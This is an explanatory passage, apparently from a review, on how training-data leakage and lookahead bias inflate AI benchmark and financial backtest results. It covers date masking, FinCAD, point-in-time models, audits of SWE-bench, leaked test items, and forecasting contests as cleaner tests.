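The instruction worked well for Gemini 1.5 Pro on this task. GPT-4o's leakage fell just as far, but its forecasts became useless. Rates of 6% or 7% may be due to chance, because a forecast equally likely to fall anywhere within 50% of the true price would come within 3% of it about 6% of the time. A low rate also doesn't prove that a forecast didn't depend on memory, because a model could recall the price and then give one different enough not to be counted as leakage.

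Leakage also depended on the task. When asked for the date of an unpredictable event, such as a shipwreck, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it despite the instruction 98% of the time if the imagined cutoff was a week before the event, and 72% of the time if it was a year before. For GPT-4o, the rates were 38% and 3.5%. None of the five prompting methods brought leakage below 38% when the models had to list notable research papers published before a given date.

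These models date from 2024, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest. The problem persisted in later models. In FinDendro's test of GPT-5, an imagined date changed how the model labeled its answers but hardly changed their accuracy. An instruction is worth including in a backtest because it is easy to add, but it is not a reason to trust the result.

### Hiding names and dates

If the model can't identify the company or year, it should have more trouble recalling the outcome. In an early test of this, Glasserman and Lin (2023) removed company names from the headlines they gave to a GPT model. According to Benhenda, this could improve the forecasts. The explanation offered is that a model's general opinion of a company can distract it from the headline. Jia cites the same work as evidence that lookahead advantages persist after names are removed.

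The two descriptions are compatible because masking removes the effects of both memory and distraction. If memory adds five points to a score and distraction takes away eight, removing both raises the score by three, and a tester might wrongly conclude that memory had no effect. The change in performance after masking therefore can't measure lookahead bias by itself.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia separates the effects of dates from those of other clues. Fifteen models received monthly figures on the US economy, exactly as published at the time, and had to propose hypotheses about where the market was heading. Each month came in four versions:

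- with the date and other identifying context
- with the date alone
- with neither
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then compared how often a model predicted falling prices in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, with how often it did so in 36 months from calm years. Adding the true date to masked figures significantly widened the gap between these two rates in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. None of the three models from 2024 in which the effect could be measured showed it.

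A forecaster in 2008 also knew the date, so some of this effect could be legitimate. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 received figures from one period labeled with a date from another, its pessimism followed the label. The gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. The model was responding more to what it knew about the period named in the prompt than to the figures.

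Hiding only the date may not be enough. For GPT-5.4 mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points and the other context by another 19.4, so removing only the date would have left more than half of the combined effect. For most models the context made no significant difference. Models can sometimes identify the period even from fully masked figures, although this was fairly uncommon for the models Jia discusses in detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right year for 20% of the masked months and Qwen3.6-27B for 9%, while guessing among 20 years would be right 5% of the time.

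As Jia puts it, masking removes "the trigger, not the knowledge". A model could still draw on what it learned about 2009 when given an unusual combination of high unemployment and falling prices, even if it couldn't name the year. Masking also removes information that a real forecaster would have had. It is most useful for comparing results with and without names and dates. If a strategy's profits disappear when these are removed, the profits need another explanation before anyone relies on them.

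An audit of this kind cost about $19–30 for a mid-priced commercial model. The tester has to record exactly how the model was run, because even the numerical precision can change the result. When Jia ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights at a higher precision than in the main test, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points.

### Subtracting what the model recalls

A third approach leaves the prompt intact and changes the model's output. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, present a method called FinCAD that runs the model on two prompts. The first contains the financial data for a given company and date. The second leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. For each possible next token, the method combines the model's two raw scores:

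adjusted score = (1 + *α*) × score with data − *α* × score from recall.

Suppose "buy" and "sell" are the only options, and the model scores "buy" one unit higher when it has the data. The probability of "buy" is then 73%. When the model relies on recall alone, the lead is two units. With *α* = 0.5, the adjusted lead is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 62%. With *α* = 1, the lead disappears.

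Choosing *α* is difficult. Before each decision, Li and colleagues ask the model to complete a sentence stating whether the company's shares rose or fell after the date in question. They increase *α* when the model is more certain than usual about that company, which suggests that it remembers what happened after that date. If a model always predicts gains for Nvidia, this probably reflects a general association with the company. An automatic search over past share prices finds the sentence wording that makes the model recall outcomes best.

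They tested the method on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trading five well-known technology shares with a starting sum of $100,000. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correction lowered returns for 2010–2020 by an average of 45%. Its Nvidia account, for example, ended at $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the average change was less than 2%. For Phi-4, returns fell by 19% in the earlier period and didn't change in 2025.

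A good correction should produce this pattern, but lower returns don't prove that the method removed what it was meant to remove. In a decade of rising prices, any change that makes a model buy less will reduce its profits. Even without the correction, Qwen2.5-14B earned less on all five shares than an investor who held them throughout, so its returns gave no sign that it knew future prices.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing rankings. Li and colleagues ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund over 2010–2020 and again over 2025. If memory distorts the earlier ranking, removing that memory should bring the ranking closer to the one for 2025.

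| Treatment of the 2010–2020 backtest | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later information | 0.48 |

Only FinCAD improved the agreement, and the gain was small. The comparison ranking is also unreliable, because a Sharpe ratio based on one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, and the 11 models' ratios in 2025 ranged only from −0.3 to 1.1. The poor results for masking and instructions suggest that an attempted fix can make a backtest less informative.

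The method also needs the raw scores for every token, which rules out most commercial models, and roughly twice the computation. A fixed version of the correction lowered DeepSeek-7B-Chat's GSM8K score by 21 points, though the average change across five general benchmarks was small for the other four models. Li and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that they haven't tested on large models.

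### Models that never saw later text

These methods are all meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has. A point-in-time model lacks that knowledge, provided the dates on its training text are right. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

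They selected the text by the date Common Crawl collected it. The old pages that make measured cutoffs too early aren't a problem here, because the aim is only to exclude later text.

Post-training is harder to keep free of later knowledge, because existing collections of example answers come from recent people or models. Yan and colleagues therefore had a current model turn documents from each year into questions and answers. The model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program rejected any pair that broke this rule. That left about 60,000 pairs per year. The rule keeps out later facts, but current models still chose which documents to use and what to ask about them, so they could have favored subjects that later turned out to matter.

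To check the cutoffs, Yan and colleagues measured perplexity on company news headlines from each quarter. For the 2020 model, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. They also asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, and it made up an answer.

They then measured lookahead bias by having the models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, the previous year's model classified each year's headlines. In the biased version, the 2024 model classified them all. A one-standard-deviation rise in the resulting signal was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the clean version and 33.0 higher in the biased one, so lookahead bias may have inflated the effect by about 17%. A portfolio based on the signals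 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 in the clean version and 3.65 in the biased one.

Yan and colleagues emphasize a larger number, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (*t* = 10.65). It comes from a regression of returns on the clean signal *f* and the difference between the biased signal *b* and the clean one:

return = *β*₁*f* + *β*₂(*b* − *f*) = (*β*₁ − *β*₂)*f* + *β*₂*b*.

The second form shows that *β*₂ is the weight on the biased signal when both signals are in the regression. Two equally good models that make different mistakes would each get a positive weight, because combining them averages out some of the mistakes. A positive *β*₂ therefore does not prove lookahead bias. Running the same regression with two models that both predate the headlines would show how large the premium is without lookahead bias.

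The direct comparison between 28.3 and 33.0 is easier to interpret, but the 2024 model may simply be better at reading. It averages 41.8% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider better training data an unlikely explanation, partly because the clean results of another family of point-in-time models were stable after 2014.

That family comes from Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu (2026), who trained 4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens in date order. In the same test, the effect of their base model's signal rose from 29.6 basis points in the clean version to 32.7 in the biased one. He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) trained a third family, ChronoGPT, also on text filtered by date. Its signals predicted returns poorly in both versions, so they provide no evidence about lookahead bias. In a general comparison of answers, DatedGPT beat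 ChronoGPT 81% of the time, and it won 47% and lost 53% of its comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter model.

All three families of point-in-time models are far less capable than current models. They score about 23–25% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Such models can sort headlines into good and bad news, but they can't replace a leading model in a backtest that requires analysis of a company's accounts. FinDendro's questions about past economic figures were also too hard for the small point-in-time models tested on them. Training one DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4,000 per model, or about $48,000 for all 12, which a university group could afford.

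With a much earlier cutoff, most modern material would be newer than the training data. A model trained only on text from before 1930 could not have memorized a computer program. If it learned to write short programs from a few examples in the prompt, that would be strong evidence of capability. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might have had too little text to learn from. Newer material can also leak into the training data through a modern introduction in a scanned book, a wrong date in a library catalog or example answers written by a current model.

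### Choosing a method

The short period after the cutoff limits some tests more than others. Estimating a portfolio's Sharpe ratio takes years of data, but a year of individual forecasts can be enough to test whether a signal predicts returns. In Gao and colleagues' data, 7,568 headlines from 2024 were enough to show that it did (*t* = 6.47). A tester who can turn the question into many separate forecasts may not need the older period.

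A tester who has to use the older period can combine several of the methods below, because they fail in different ways. Each prompt, mask or value of *α* counts as another try under the corrections described earlier, so it is best to choose them in advance.

| What the tester has | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate forecasts from after the cutoff, or time to wait for them | Test only on newer material | One period may not represent others |
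| Text answers only, and little money | Compare true, hidden and false dates | Detects the influence of dates but doesn't remove the model's knowledge |
| Probabilities of the answers | The recall test with only a company and a date | A positive result may reflect big news; a null result doesn't clear the model |
| The weights of an open model, and twice the computation | Subtract the recalled answer | Partial, and tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
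| A simple task, such as classifying headlines | An existing point-in-time model | Much less skill than current models |
| Thousands of dollars per model and a team that can train it | A new point-in-time model for the dates needed | The same lack of skill; post-training can bring in later knowledge |
| None of these | Instructions and masking, with results reported both with and without them | The remaining bias is unknown |

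## How much of the reported gains carried over to new items

The share of reported gains that carries over to new items varies by field. In mathematics, leading models have kept most of their gains. In programming, faulty tests and uneven difficulty make the loss hard to measure. In numerical forecasting, the result depends on the kind of data.

### From school arithmetic to contests

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' accuracy on GSM8K with their accuracy on GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that people wrote in the same style. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to lose more, which points to memorization, but the leading models lost little or nothing. A loss of 8% could reorder models that were a few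 points apart, but it could explain only a small part of a gain of, say, 40 points.

Contest results support a similar conclusion about larger gains. On the 2025 AIME, MathArena reported scores of 12% for GPT-4o and 95% for GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 recalled all eight problems with known older versions, it must have solved about 20 of the other 22. At least 56 of the 83 points between the two models therefore came from problems with no known older version. The contest is an imperfect holdout because GPT-5 came out six months later, and its post-training could have included the problems. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, so progress in contest mathematics is unlikely to be mostly recall.

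### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

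The first is faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that could neither recall nor guess the missing requirements would score at most about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

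The second reason is that models could recall some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed parts of them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

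GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that it associated with a later version of the software. These 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The record had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Recall may not have caused that rise, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the requirements and earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks. But a gain of a few points near the top of this benchmark is no longer good evidence of better programming.

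OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks where its probes had found fewer leaks, none of them a complete fix. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and retracts the recommendation.

The top score of 80.3% is a reason for caution. One of the two reviews judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, leaving 531 (72.6%), so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the tasks judged broken. Tests that check too little can explain about 30 of these passes, because they accept incomplete fixes. The model passed the other 26 or more despite overly strict tests or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have recalled the fix or inferred the requirement from the surrounding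 code, or the reviewers may have been wrong about the task.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would help most here, because it would show whether a gain remains after the faulty and leaked tasks are removed.

### Fresh software tasks

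*SWE-rebench* makes a more direct comparison between models' results on the fresh tasks in its benchmark and their results on SWE-bench Verified. It concludes that contamination may have inflated some scores on the older benchmark.

Two trackers give results for early 2026. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* covers the January tasks, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* covers the February tasks.

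| Model | January tasks | February tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.7% (very high effort) | 64.4% (medium effort) |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |

The best January score is 28 points below the record on SWE-bench Verified, but the best February score is about 16 points below it. The models can't have improved that much in a month without retraining, so either the February tasks were easier or chance played a part. February had 57 tasks. January probably had 48, since the shares of tasks that Wizwand lists as solved at least once in five attempts are all multiples of 1/48. With so few tasks, the chance error of a score is six or seven points. The tracker reports an error of about one point for Claude Opus 4.6, but this evidently covers only the variation between runs.

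The order of the models is not clear evidence of contamination either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 4.5 on the January tasks, 47.1% to 43.8%, but chance could easily explain this. According to notes on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash Preview slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 57.6% to 56.5%, as it had in Google's results on SWE-bench Verified. The lower scores on fresh tasks could therefore mean that models had memorized older tasks, that the new tasks are harder, or both. Comparing the results with those of a model that had not trained on the older tasks could separate these explanations.

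Another option is to write new tasks instead of collecting them. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, with private reference solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%, and the three weakest of the seven models scored 32–34%.

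These scores show that the best models can do much of the work on long changes for which no solution was public, though not reliably. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The difference between these scores and older ones doesn't measure memorization, because Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models and gave partial credit.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

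MaxxBench makes small changes to existing coding tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The models' ranking stayed the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that had stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, had a slightly larger drop in score, but a difference of 2.5 points on 89 tasks means little.

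The altered tasks are not a temporal holdout, because the alteration doesn't depend on when a model's training data ended. They may also be harder, since each new requirement adds a way to fail. If a model that had never seen the originals lost 10 points on the altered versions, familiarity with the originals would explain only 5.8 points of Kimi's drop and 3.3 of DeepSeek's. The replication shows that high scores don't fully carry over to slightly different tasks, but the cause is unclear without such a model for comparison.

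### Leaked test items in four base models

The same paper provides much more direct evidence of contamination. It tested four base models and counted an item as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question, any options and the answer without having been shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems along with their reference solutions, in one case including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

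*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% | 16.6 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 points |

ERNIE falls from first to last, and Hy3-preview moves from third to first. Leaving the leaked items out instead gives a very different result for ERNIE. The last column follows from the published figures:

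| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100%, on six items |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86.5% |

On the remaining GSM8K items, ERNIE loses about 5 points instead of 74. The smaller loss doesn't rule out contamination, because these items come from the same public test files and ERNIE may have trained on them without reciting them word for word. Its ability on problems like GSM8K's could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

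The leaks are strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test items, but its fall to last place depends on how the correction counts the leaked items. Newly written problems of the same kind, like those in GSM1k, would measure the loss without either correction. The results for DeepSeek and Hy3-preview are more informative because their averages hardly change even if every leaked item counts as wrong. Verbatim recall of the kind this test detects therefore can't explain much of their scores, though they could still have recalled items that they didn't write out.

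### Rainfall, page views and exchange rates

Time-series foundation models forecast series of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. Developers train each model on a large collection of series so that it can forecast a new series without further fitting. A holdout is especially useful here because the benchmarks come from the same public archives as the training data.

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. All the forecasts start on January 1, 2026, after the release of every pretrained model. The paper scores them by mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average error by the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the earlier data. A seasonal naive forecast simply repeats the value from the previous season. Lower scores are better.

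| Data | Best classical method | Best model trained on that data | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

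Pretrained models performed best in the first five groups. A classical method came first on electricity, though the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other, including the seasonal naive forecast. Where pretrained models won, they beat classical methods by 12–28%, but their lead over models trained on the same data was often smaller, and it was less than 1% for air quality.

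The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the training data of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models placed an average of 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia data and only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of those series can't explain the difference. This looks like task familiarity, since TimesFM was trained on years of similar page views, though not on those from 2026. The effect is modest, and some other feature of TimesFM could also suit it to this kind of data.

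A second test, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), found less of an advantage in forecasts of 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3 had an average scaled error of 0.607, compared with 0.540 for the classical method AutoARIMA. The difference was not significant, and TimesFM-3 clearly beat only the seasonal naive forecast.

Neither study measures how much leakage had inflated the older results. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured this for rainfall in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They compared the forecasting model Chronos's performance on 299 stretches of rain-gauge data from 2010–2014 that were in its released training files with its performance on 300 from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the first group, apparently because their rainfall was harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty,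 Yang and colleagues estimated that the advantage of having seen the data was at most 5.7% of the model's prediction loss.

A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading here. One Chronos model's loss was about 8% lower on rainfall data from June 2024 onward than on 2010–2014 data from the same network. Neither set was in the training data, but the newer rainfall was easier to predict. To find out when memorization matters, the researchers planted exact copies of series in the training data of six models. Chronos had seen each day of the rainfall records only about once, whereas five of the six models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a copied series before they predicted it noticeably better, and the sixth showed no effect after 320.

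A reported gain can also shrink on new data because the original comparison was unfair. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a review by Bergmeir that found that papers in this field often implement the classical methods poorly, choose them selectively or leave them out.

Recall is a more serious concern with general language models because their training text covers many public series. *Recall Residualisation* asked five of them for forecasts and, separately, for the values they remembered, then used regression to remove whatever the forecasts shared with the remembered values. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes fell from as much as 0.93 to 0.17 or less. Recall could therefore account for nearly all the apparent skill, but the test doesn't establish that it did. If a model remembered every value perfectly, removing the remembered values would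 remove the whole correlation with outcomes, however well the model could forecast without recall.

### Answers that did not exist yet

Forecasting contests avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equally good:

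| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Both teams answer the same questions, so a harder set doesn't by itself favor either side. The improvement of almost 20 points since mid-2025 can't come from remembered outcomes. Some of it may come from the bots' better search tools and prompts rather than from their language models.

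The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). However, the *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be more than 6 points behind or about 6 ahead. Even at the lower end, the bots did much better than in mid-2025. The close result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In another contest, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records.

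In mathematics, First Proof uses research problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet public. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in the second batch, in June. A score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each of five systems got one attempt per problem in the third batch, in October, and about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The experts scored attribution separately from correctness, which helps to identify solutions that rely on earlier work without credit.

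An open problem is an even cleaner test because nobody has a solution that could leak. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The models could draw on known techniques, but no training text contained a proof.

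Such a proof is stronger evidence of capability than any score on an old benchmark, but it doesn't give a success rate, because developers choose which problems to try and have little reason to announce failures. First Proof's ten problems were fixed in advance, so they are better for estimating that rate.

Proving an open theorem doesn't show that a model's gain on a particular benchmark was real. A model can solve new problems and still recall old ones, as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a new version of a model scores 85% on an old benchmark, up from 70% for the previous version, and also proves an open theorem. The extra 15 points could come entirely from leaked items, particularly if the proof took far more computation than the benchmark run. Measuring how much of the gain carries over requires testing both versions on the same new items.
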